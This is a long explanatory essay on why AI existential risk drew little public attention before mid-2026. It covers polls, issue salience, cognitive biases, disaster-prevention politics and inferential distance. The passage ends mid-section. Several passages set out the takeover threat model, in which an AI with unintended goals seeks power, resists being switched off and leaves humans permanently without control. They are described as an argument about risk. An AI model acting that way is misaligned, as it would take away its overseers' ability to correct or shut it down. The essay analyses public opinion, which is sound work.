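# Why AI existential risk has long received little public attention

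## What has to be explained: worry without attention or priority

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. People could survive such a loss, for example in a world where machines make every important decision and humans can never regain control. Lost jobs, biased software, fraud and even a disaster that kills millions do not count as existential as long as the survivors can still recover and change course.

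The computer pioneer Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control. For decades, mostly novelists and a small number of researchers considered the idea. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, well-known scientists and the heads of large AI companies discussed it in open letters and interviews, and pollsters asked the public about it. Many people said they were worried, but few of them looked the subject up, ranked it high among their country's problems or did anything about it. Politicians gave it little time, apart from occasions such as the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. This partly changed in 2026. Attention surged in September, the month of a much-discussed resignation, and AI became an issue in the US midterm elections that November. The long neglect that needs explaining therefore lasted until the middle of 2026.

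The argument for taking the risk seriously is roughly as follows. Several companies are trying to build AI that does nearly all intellectual work better than people do, including designing better AI. Engineers do not write such a system's goals directly but train it until its behaviour looks right, and they have no dependable way to check how it will behave in situations the training did not cover. If it ended up with a goal its makers did not intend, more money, computers and influence would usually help it achieve that goal, and being switched off would prevent it from doing so. A wide range of mistaken goals would therefore lead it to gain power and resist correction. If such systems became far more capable than people, and companies and governments had come to depend on them, people might be unable to take back control. In another version of the argument, a small group of people uses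 AI to build a weapon that could kill nearly everyone, or to seize power that nobody can later challenge. Critics reject one or more of these steps, and some think the public was right to focus on other issues.

### Concern, salience, attention and political action

Concern here means how worried people say they are when a pollster asks about a danger. The pollster names the danger, and respondents pick a point on a scale. They don't have to weigh it against other dangers or give anything up to say they are worried.

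Salience is how high people rank an issue against others. Pollsters measure it by asking what the most important problem facing the country is, or which issues will decide a person's vote. Some pollsters provide a list of answers. Others ask respondents to come up with their own, and issues people rarely think about are less likely to come up that way.

The evidence for attention is behaviour: how much people read, search for, share and report on a subject in a given period. Researchers count searches, articles and readers. Political action is also behaviour, but it requires more of people. Citizens join groups, give money, phone their representatives or switch their votes, and politicians draft bills, hold hearings and campaign on the subject. Membership rolls, campaign accounts, election results and the legislative record each measure part of this activity.

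A person can easily have one of the four without the others. A resident of an earthquake zone may tell a pollster that a big earthquake worries them, name rent as the issue that decides their vote, and read nothing about building codes all year. These responses are consistent with each other, so a headline reading "most people fear AI" is a poor guide to what most people will do.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites political science research finding that elites and institutions decide the outcome of low-salience issues, and that public opinion has much less influence on them. Majorities in many surveys favour strong regulation of AI. On this account, a legislature can ignore such a majority with little political risk as long as those voters base their votes on other issues.

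### The record before 2026

Concern was already broad in 2023, when 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Polls that asked about losing control of AI, a wider category than extinction, found more concern. Trippenbach and colleagues put the share concerned at around 60% and describe it as steady, based on several polls, including a British government survey from 2023 and their own from 2025.

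Survey results from those years were mixed. Some surveys found that concern about AI's harms was declining and others that optimism was cautiously growing, while worry about specific harms such as job losses and deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people) rose. Experts and the general public also tended to rate a catastrophe as unlikely. A majority could still have been concerned, since people can worry about an unlikely outcome because it would be so bad. But the finding does suggest that many of the people who called themselves concerned did not expect a catastrophe to happen.

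The fullest evidence on salience from this period comes from the Seismic Foundation, an organisation that wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, so enthusiasm does not explain the low rank. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, note that a 2019 survey had also found low salience for AI's dangers to society. AI still ranked low in 2025, even though ChatGPT had been released and news about AI had increased enormously since the earlier survey.

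Their data on attention track public searches. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, the Center for AI Safety published a short statement on the risk of extinction, and governments met at Bletchley Park. Journalists covered all of this prominently, but searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose because the press was reporting on the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, after conversations with an AI chatbot, and people went online to find out more.

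Search figures measure public attention only roughly. Google Trends, the usual tool, shows a term's popularity relative to other terms or to its own peak, not the number of searches, so "low" always means low compared with something else. Counting searches for the phrase would also miss frightened people who type something different, such as "will AI kill us", or who read the newspaper and search for nothing. But these limits do not easily explain the contrast with August 2025, when the same public, using the same search engines, reacted at once to a story about AI and a child after barely reacting to warnings that AI could endanger everyone.

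Trippenbach and colleagues judge that three years of prominent warnings produced no mass political mobilisation. They have a stake in that judgement, since their paper argues that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They base this recommendation partly on a message test (a study that shows people different texts and measures the effect). The standard is also high, since few causes achieve mass mobilisation in three years. But their summary of the polls doesn't make their own field look better than the polls do, and the low ranking they report for 2025 matches what other pollsters found in the United States a year later.

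### Concern in 2026

When YouGov repeated its comparison in 2026, liberals and conservatives had moved apart. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had fallen one point to 44%. Any overall growth in concern between the two surveys therefore came from the left or the centre. In 2023 the two groups had differed little, and conservatives were if anything slightly more worried than liberals. Party loyalty therefore can't explain the early neglect, though it can keep an issue from getting attention by making half the public reject it immediately.

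Three more polls followed in September 2026, when the subject was receiving heavy news coverage. The earliest was an online survey of 2,064 US adults, conducted for Politico on 13–15 September. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of those who had voted for Donald Trump. That gap is narrower than the one YouGov found, though YouGov grouped people by ideology rather than by vote. Trump had publicly played down the danger, which may have lowered the figure among his supporters.

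In the same survey, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make the products look powerful. 48% agreed that AI was already good enough and that developers should pause, while 31% wanted development to continue. Public First, the London-based firm that ran the survey, is a different organisation from Public First Action, a US campaign group.

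A few days later CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that more of them wanted to slow development than to stop it. The Quinnipiac University Poll then interviewed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat), while only 11% were not concerned at all. A larger share, 86%, wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the people who run those companies.

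The Quinnipiac figure is well above the roughly 60% found in earlier years, but the difference proves little because the earlier polls asked about loss of control and also covered other countries. On the only Quinnipiac question with a stated precedent, 53% in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same share as in the university's March 2026 poll, before attention surged. Americans' general opinion of AI therefore changed little, at least between spring and autumn. Concern had been high for years before the surge, so a rise in concern is unlikely to have caused it.

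### Priority in 2026

The results were very different when AI had to compete with other issues. In June 2026 the polling firm Echelon Insights asked voters to pick the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of sixteen. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of another 3% (*June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline*, 2026). Across both choices, 46% picked cost of living and 29% picked political corruption. AI's 4% total was the same as that for taxes and drug abuse, and slightly below the 6% for the environment.

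A month later the Pew Research Center asked registered voters, without giving them a list to choose from, which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% named something economic, 9% government ethics and reform, 7% immigration and 5% healthcare. It lists every answer given by at least 4% of voters, and AI is not among them.

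In the same Pew survey of 3,554 adults, 22% said they agreed with the Democrats on AI policy, 23% with the Republicans and 51% with neither. "Neither" got no more than 33% on any of the eleven other subjects in the survey. A voter who cared a great deal about AI in July 2026 had no obvious party to support on the issue, and neither party had made the issue its own. When parties don't compete over an issue, its salience can stay low, because people learn which issues matter in an election partly from hearing candidates argue about them.

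Congressional staff expected AI to matter little to voters. In the April 2026 edition of Punchbowl News' regular survey of senior congressional staff, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% put AI or data centres (the warehouses of computers on which AI runs) among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. Democratic and Republican staff differed little, at 7% and 5%, and 93% of all staff surveyed named inflation and the cost of living. Echelon's results from two months later suggest that the staff judged voters correctly, so Congress was not overlooking a public outcry about AI up to the summer of 2026.

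By October AI was higher on the list, though still far from the top. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC surveyed 1,119 adults on 8–12 October and asked which issues were among the most important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. The pollsters also asked registered voters what the next Congress should concentrate on. Sanders and Catalini's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) reports that about four in ten wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority, about the same share as for investigating the Trump administration and a larger share than for ending military aid to Israel. Roughly eight in ten gave high priority to lowering the cost of living and seven in ten to ending the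 war.

Gallup's pre-election ranking follows the same pattern. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as the top issues. According to *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026), half of registered voters called the economy extremely important, and half said the same of healthcare. EconoTimes reports that in Gallup's survey, 47% called Iran extremely important and 30% said so of data centre construction.

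In the last poll before the vote, Reuters and Ipsos questioned 1,765 adults from 29 October to 2 November. Asked for the single issue that would decide their vote, 48% of registered voters said the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, so few named anything else. Yet *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reports that 42% of the same voters rated limits on the construction of AI data centres as very important or as the most important issue. Fewer, 38%, said the same of keeping transgender girls and women out of women's sports, a staple of recent Republican campaigns.

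### How one public can look alarmed and indifferent

Polls published within about two weeks of each other in the autumn of 2026 found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival and that 35% counted AI among the issues most important to their vote. The figure in June was 1%. Most of the difference between these numbers comes from the form of the questions.

The lowest results come from questions that allow only one or two answers and so record only the top of each person's list. If every voter had ranked AI fourth out of sixteen issues, Echelon's question would have returned 0% for AI, exactly as if nobody cared. A result of 1% therefore shows that AI was almost nobody's top issue, but not whether most people ranked it in the middle or at the bottom.

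The AP-NORC question let respondents name as many issues as they liked. The five percentages in the EconoTimes account add up to 337, so the average person named more than three of those five issues, and 35% is modest by comparison. It still shows that AI mattered somewhat to a sizeable minority, which the single-choice question did not capture. But it can't show that concern grew. The question format changed between June and October, so the jump from 1% to 35% doesn't measure what happened in September.

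The concern question is even looser, because respondents don't have to weigh AI risk against anything else. It also encourages agreement by introducing a frightening idea and offering a mild way to accept it. Nearly half of Quinnipiac's 73% said "somewhat", and the largest single group among those who saw a risk in the Politico poll said "moderate". Without the mild answers, the two results are nearly the same: 38% were very concerned in the Quinnipiac poll, and 37% saw a significant risk or near-certainty in the Politico poll. The match may be partly luck, since one question asks about a feeling and the other about a likelihood. Still, a little over a third is a more believable estimate of how many Americans were more than mildly worried in September 2026 than either headline majority.

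People who worry about AI are not necessarily worried about human survival. "Artificial intelligence" on a list of election issues also covers jobs, schools, electricity bills and chatbots for children, so the 35% in the AP-NORC poll is an upper limit for concern about existential risk, and the true figure is probably much lower. Voters can oppose data centres because of noise or the price of power and have no opinion about extinction. In Quinnipiac's polling, 72% opposed a data centre in their own community, about as many as were concerned for human survival, but these were not necessarily the same people. Even those who fear for humanity do not all fear machines slipping out of control. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) doing the harm themselves.

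The puzzle is smaller than "most people fear extinction and do nothing" suggests, but it still needs explaining. A sceptic could argue, with some justification, that people say yes to pollsters about all sorts of dangers, that only a minority give strong answers, and that answers to ranking questions are a better guide to what people care about. But the 38% who were very concerned amount to roughly 100 million American adults, and a movement that recruited one in a thousand of them would have 100,000 members. These people also told pollsters that they feared for the survival of the species, and extinction would seem to make concerns such as the cost of living irrelevant.

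### Five explanations

The rival explanations of the gap mostly differ over what keeps people who hear of the danger from acting on it. The first is that people and governments neglect dangers that seem distant and have no precedent, however large the possible loss. The second is inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the speaker's conclusion. The third is that people understand the warning well enough but do not pass it on and soon forget it, so each burst of publicity dies away. The fourth is that the gains from AI go to a few companies that can pay for lobbying, while the benefit of safety is spread over everyone, so nobody in particular has reason to fund a campaign for it. The fifth is that the case for existential risk was too weak or too speculative to deserve more attention than it got.

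## The view that people and governments neglect distant and unprecedented dangers

People mostly learn what to fear from events that have already happened, and voters mostly reward leaders for results they can see. If both are true, a danger that has never occurred and may lie years ahead will get little attention, however many people it could kill. This would apply to extinction from any cause. Most of the experiments behind the idea concern floods, birds and drinking water rather than AI.

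### Judging danger by what comes to mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, has warned for over two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), he collected other people's experiments to explain why the public might underrate such dangers.

One of the biases is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1973 by asking whether more English words start with R or have R as their third letter. Most people said more start with R, because words like "rope" are easier to recall than words like "park", but more words have R in third place. The habit also seems to distort people's estimates of what kills them. Participants in a 1978 study thought accidents caused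 about as many deaths as disease, when disease caused about sixteen times as many. In a follow-up study, researchers counted reports of deaths in two newspapers and found that people's errors correlated strongly with the coverage (0.85 and 0.89). Newspapers also print what readers already fear, so the correlation doesn't prove that the coverage caused the errors.

Research on floods may help explain why people neglect disasters that nobody has seen. People turn down flood insurance even when subsidies push its price far below the fair value, and Robert Kates concluded in 1962 that people did not worry about losses greater than those from floods they had recently lived through. Dams can make this worse by stopping small floods, which gives people a false sense of security. The rare flood that gets past the dam then does so much damage that average yearly losses rise. Yudkowsky infers that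 people treat small past harms as the upper limit of what can happen. On this reasoning, someone whose worst experience with AI is a chatbot's wrong answer would mainly expect more wrong answers.

Extinction is the extreme case because no one would be left to remember it. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) quotes the journalist Bryan Walsh as saying of asteroids and species-ending diseases that "we treat them as unreal", regardless of what science and statistics indicate.

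AI is a slightly odd example because most people can picture a machine takeover, having seen one in films. Yudkowsky complained in 2006 that reporters treated the *Terminator* films almost as a historical case. Trippenbach and colleagues think such films help audiences imagine a loss of control but also make the danger look like a superhero plot. One commenter on the forum post *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* recalls finding the arguments for AI doom convincing but resisting the conclusion because it sounded silly.

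Availability doesn't clearly predict that people will underrate AI. The participants in 1978 also overestimated rare causes of death, and vivid detail can make an unlikely event seem more likely than it is. In an experiment that Yudkowsky cites, business students due to travel to Bangkok were willing to pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home alone, but $7.44 for insurance that covered the whole trip. The polls also cast some doubt on the idea that people can't take an unprecedented danger seriously, because they found wide concern about AI and human survival.

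Availability works better as an explanation of low salience, because people deal with rent and food prices every week but are rarely reminded of extinction.

### Insensitivity to the number of lives

Even people who accept that a disaster is possible may not care about it in proportion to its size. In the best-known experiment on this, researchers told three groups that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds drowned each year in uncovered oil ponds, and asked how much extra tax they would accept to pay for nets. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this scope neglect. The most widely accepted explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and choose an amount based on how that makes them feel, so the number of birds hardly affects their answer. Others think people are paying for the good feeling of contributing, or have a fixed sum in mind for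 the environment.

The amount people say they would pay to save human lives also rises much less than the number of lives at stake. When researchers made the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water 600 times larger, the amount people said they would pay rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. Another team varied the number of lives saved by a factor of ten and found no effect. Both studies asked about hypothetical payments, and people may think harder about real ones.

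Scope neglect could explain why a danger to eight billion people gets no more attention than a danger to eighty thousand, but not why the larger danger gets less, as the searches after Adam Raine's death suggest it did. The idea that people respond to a mental picture explains this better, because a boy with a name and a family is much easier to picture than human extinction.

Yudkowsky suspects that extinction puts people into a different way of thinking. He describes people who would never hurt a child hearing of an existential risk and replying, "Well, maybe the human species doesn't really deserve to survive." This evidence is anecdotal, though the reaction is recognisable. People have a reason to care even without multiplying large numbers, since extinction would kill them and their families.

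How people respond to a danger may depend more on whether others seem calm than on any calculation of the risk. In experiments in the late 1960s, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were waiting. Of those waiting alone, 75% reported it. When three unsuspecting people waited together, someone reported it only 38% of the time, and a person waiting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time. The usual explanation is that each person sees that the others aren't alarmed and decides there is no emergency.

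An unprecedented danger is ambiguous, and people have little to judge it by except how others react. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, writes in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that people laughed on camera when AI existential risk first came up at the White House.

### Underestimating exponential growth

Trippenbach and colleagues add a bias about exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period. People who try to extend such a series in their heads usually guess far too low. The paper cites experiments going back to 1975 and work from 2021 showing that highly educated people make this mistake even when they know about it.

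People who expect exponential growth to be linear can greatly underestimate it. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the computing power used to train AI models doubled about every six months during the boom in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. At that rate, it would be 4 times as large after one year and 1,024 times as large after five. Someone who watched the first year and expected the same absolute increase every year would predict that it would be only 16 times as large after five years, which is too low by a factor of 64.

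Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this bias leads readers to dismiss scenarios such as *AI 2027*, published in 2025, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI. Readers have no intuitive sense of that kind of growth, so the story seems unrealistic to them.

The bias is well established, but its role in public opinion about AI is an inference. More computing power doesn't translate directly into more ability, let alone more danger, and critics dispute whether AI will accelerate its own progress in this way. Some people who dismiss the scenario understand the arithmetic but reject the premise.

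### Reminders of death

The most disputed claim is that people push away talk of extinction because they don't want to think about dying. It comes from terror management theory, which psychologists proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, awareness of death makes people anxious, and they protect themselves by holding more tightly to their culture's values. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book Yudkowsky co-wrote, catches people's attention and then provokes most of them to dismiss it.

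In a typical experiment, some participants write about how their own death makes them feel and what they think will happen to them as they die. The others answer the same questions about dental pain. The researchers then look for signs of defensiveness. In a 1994 study, Americans who had just thought about death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one.

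Hundreds of studies have tested the idea, many of them with few participants. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, note that the first study had 32 and some later ones had as few as 17. Small studies often find large effects by chance, and journals have tended to publish those and leave out studies that found no effect.

Several newer attempts to replicate the effect have failed. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated the 1994 experiment in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 participants. Half followed a procedure that the team refined with advice from several of the original researchers, and half designed their own from the published description. Neither group found the effect. Sætrevik and Sjåstad, in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, did not find it either, with 101 participants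 in Norway and 784 in the United States. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, pooled their own failed attempts and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero.

The theory still has some support. *Managing the terror of publication bias* checked whether the significant results in 860 published studies were as strong as real effects would produce, and found signs that some of the effects are real. Klein and colleagues don't rule out an effect either. They collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election, and at least one of the original researchers had said they would not run the study at such a time.

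Rife and colleagues did get a positive result, in 22 laboratories across 11 countries, but they tested an earlier step. People who had written about death filled in word puzzles with more death-related words (COFF followed by two blanks, for example, can become "coffin" or "coffee"), so writing about death puts death in people's minds, at least briefly. The experiment did not examine whether they then become defensive or stop listening to a warning.

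This is the weakest part of the psychological case. Even a reliable effect on how Americans rate essays about America would be weak evidence of how they respond to news about AI. Health campaigns also routinely mention death without driving everyone away.

### Why prevention wins few votes

A leader who spends money to prevent a disaster must immediately raise taxes or give up other projects. If the spending works, voters never see the disaster it prevented and can't easily tell good preparation from luck. The benefit may also come years later, under a successor from the other party. A leader who waits can be seen handing out aid after the disaster. Yudkowsky quotes the writer Nassim Taleb, who calls prevention "generally a silent and thankless activity".

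Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this on the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 counties with the vote for the party that held the White House. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. They looked at changes within each county over time, so a county that always votes Republican, or always floods, could not produce a false result by itself. They also controlled for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

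Spending on disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. Increasing relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county added about 0.77 percentage points to the party's vote, and across the country one extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. The government's budget also favored relief, which received an average of $3.05 billion a year between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million for preparedness.

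Preparedness was still a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that spending 1% more on preparedness over two four-year election cycles, about $6.7 million, cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar spent. Flood defences also prevent damage in later cycles. Allowing 6% a year for wear and 4% for the interest the money could have earned elsewhere, Healy and Malhotra put the total value of a dollar of preparedness at about $15. This is an average over past projects, and the next dollar would probably save less because governments tend to start with the most urgent work.

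Voters seem to reward money that they personally receive. Disaster relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it was spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went directly to individuals, and protection from extinction never could, because it would go to everyone at once. Short memories and delayed benefits don't fully explain why voters neglect preparedness. Spending over the three years before an election won about as much support as spending in the final year, and voters ignored preparedness projects even when they started and finished within a single presidential term.

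Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, reject the conclusion that voters don't value prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government agreed, and prevention stayed ahead after respondents read arguments for relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as those on other subjects. Gilens and colleagues suggest that prevention may win no votes because voters seldom hear about it. Relief follows an event that is already in the news. State legislators also wrongly believe that their constituents care more about relief, so they have little reason to publicise prevention.

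Both studies can be right. A person can favour prevention when a survey describes it, yet not know on election day what the president spent on flood defences. Survey respondents also give up nothing by supporting prevention, as in the polls on AI. The ballot measures are harder to dismiss because people were voting on actual policy, but they were voting on prevention as a separate question, which they never do in a presidential election.

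A disaster can make prevention popular for a while. In January 2005, experts were calling the flood defences of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but Californians didn't approve $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control until 2006, after Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans. Even in New Orleans, interest soon faded. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. In mid-2008, only 2% called hurricane protection their top concern. The second question was narrower, but that alone can't explain so large a drop.

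With an existential risk, there is no chance to learn from the first disaster. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, calls this problem "the tragedy of the uncommons". The name plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery. Fishing communities, however, can watch their catches fall and agree on limits. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of a lecture by Wiener, attributes the neglect of rare catastrophes to a lack of examples to recall, numbness to mass death, and weak deterrence. Deterrence is presumably weak because a large enough catastrophe would leave no court or electorate to punish the people responsible.

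Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks, whereas the public often worries more than experts about dangers people have experienced. AI fits this pattern only partly. Researchers raised the alarm long before most people had heard of the idea, but by 2023 concern was also widespread among the public. In a 2022 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%. That probability doesn't measure worry, but it hardly suggests that researchers were far more alarmed than everyone else.

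### Asteroids and nuclear war

Governments have acted on the threat of asteroids, which Walsh gives as an example of a danger that people treat as unreal. Astronomers have searched for objects on a collision course with Earth since the 1990s, and in 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by deliberately crashing a spacecraft into it.

*Heaven Can't Wait* (Marks, 2015) criticises the planetary defence policy of its time. It opens with NASA's administrator telling Congress in 2013 that an asteroid impact was "not an issue that we should worry about in the near term". Even so, asteroids have received more attention than most unprecedented dangers.

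Governments have acted on asteroids partly because impacts have precedents. Marks (2022) mentions the object about 10 kilometres wide that wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago and the one about 60 metres wide that exploded over Siberia in 1908. Astronomers can also track an asteroid and calculate its chance of hitting the Earth, and current policy gives priority to such estimates. Nobody can do the same calculation for AI. Searching for asteroids is cheap too, and no large industry loses money when one is found. Specialists and a few officials could build the programme without the public considering asteroids a major problem. The case therefore shows that governments can act on a danger outside living memory, but not that such a danger can hold the public's attention.

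Nuclear war did hold public attention, even though nobody had lived through a full one. *The Day After*, a television film broadcast in the United States in November 1983, shows a nuclear attack on the American Midwest and the slow deaths that follow. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that raised an issue's salience and mobilised the public. The film is about little except mass death, so this effect would be surprising if people reliably avoided reminders of mortality.

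Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was more familiar than an AI takeover is. Atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, schoolchildren had seen the pictures, and millions had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. But that experience was more common in Europe and Japan than among the film's American audience. Bombing had not devastated cities on the US mainland, and Americans under 38 were born after the war. Most viewers knew that kind of destruction from photographs and films.

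Second-hand images may therefore be enough, provided people believe they show something real. In 1983 the United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons ready to launch. A large campaign against these weapons was already under way, so it is hard to say how much the film achieved by itself. Warnings about AI had no such support for most of their history, because nobody had built anything like the systems they described.

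### When the warnings are about this decade

Distance in time was a reasonable explanation for the lack of public attention when the danger seemed to be a later generation's problem. But by 2026, many warnings, including *AI 2027*, were about the next few years.

Shulman and Thornley base their case for prevention on the interests of people alive today, so it doesn't depend on unborn generations either. They start from published estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk over the century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people out of a population of up to 9 billion, so an American's risk of dying in one within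 ten years is at least five-ninths of 1.85%, or about 1%. This is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

These inputs are judgements, and the largest, the one for AI, is also the most speculative. The calculation still shows that anyone who accepts them has a selfish reason to care. People plan much further than ten years ahead when they take out mortgages and save for pensions.

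The public still paid little attention to AI existential risk and gave it low priority until the middle of 2026, more than a year after *AI 2027* appeared. The danger's distance in time can help explain the earlier decades of neglect, but it explains much less of the neglect in the last two or three years.

A defender of this view could answer that a danger can feel distant even when its predicted date is near. As PauseAI points out, many people have predicted the end of the world and all have been wrong so far, so listeners take the new forecast for another doomsday prophecy. That may be true, but it would mean that people neglect the danger mainly because they disbelieve the forecast and the danger is unprecedented, and that distance explains little of the neglect.

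The objection is weaker against the argument about governments. A US president who took office in January 2025 will leave in January 2029, so a catastrophe in 2030 would happen under a successor, while the downsides of restricting AI companies would come immediately.

The psychological biases are supposed to be stable features of how people think, so they can't have changed much between June and September 2026, when attention to AI surged. They can help explain why attention stayed low for so long, but the surge must have had another cause, such as an event people could picture or an argument they could finally follow.

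## The view that the argument takes too many steps to convey

Almost anyone can follow a warning about an asteroid. People already know that rocks fall and that big ones do more damage than small ones, so an astronomer only has to say where and when it will hit. Someone who warns about AI has to introduce several unfamiliar ideas, each of which makes sense only to a listener who has accepted the ones before it. The more of these steps there are, which is to say the greater the inferential distance, the more people will get confused or object at one of them and dismiss the warning without having considered the whole case.

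### Why speakers misjudge the distance

Yudkowsky described the problem in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), an essay about explanation in general, not AI. Humans evolved, he writes, in hunter-gatherer bands of at most 200 people, who had no writing and all knew roughly the same things. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis is or why they should drink water. Explanations rarely needed more than one new idea at a time, and Yudkowsky thinks people still expect them to be that short. When an explanation fails, the speaker usually goes back only one step, although the listener needs them to go back two or more.

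Listeners also make a mistake when they assume that someone whose claim has no obvious support is lying or foolish. In a small band, such a person probably was, because nobody had a large body of knowledge that the others had never heard of. In Yudkowsky's example, a biologist defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist finds this a strong argument because he knows how well simple theories have done since Newton. Someone without that background finds it only mildly interesting and takes the biologist's certainty for arrogance, while the biologist decides that non-scientists are idiots.

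A listener six steps away is in an even worse position. A speaker who backs up one step starts from a premise the listener has never accepted. The listener hears a bare assertion, and the speaker's confidence makes it sound crazier. Yudkowsky expects that pointing out how much background the subject takes won't help, because the audience will find that condescending.

The evolutionary story is speculation, and the essay offers no data for it. But an experiment supports the claim that speakers overestimate how much they get across. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song while someone else tried to name it. According to Temple Law School's *BRAIN LESSONS*, the tappers expected their listeners to succeed half the time, but the listeners identified only 3 of 120 songs. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and seem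 to have assumed that the tapping conveyed it.

Tapping is an extreme case because it removes nearly everything that makes a song recognisable. In a normal conversation, a puzzled person can also ask a question, but many don't. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI writes that British parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that an idea sounds stupid. She judges a meeting by what they do afterwards, such as introducing her to a colleague.

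### The steps, and where newcomers stop

People who make the case for existential risk from AI divide it up in different ways. One version has six steps:

1. AI could become better than people at nearly all intellectual work.
2. This could happen soon enough that people need to prepare now.
3. Such systems would pursue goals, and would not just answer questions.
4. Developers have no reliable way to make those goals the ones they intended.
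5. A system with the wrong goals would try to gain power and keep people from switching it off, and it could succeed.
6. The result could be extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

The best evidence on where ordinary people stop accepting the argument comes from the United States in 2023. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while 26% disagreed. It then put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments of the 31% who disagreed this time into themes, with some comments counted under more than one.

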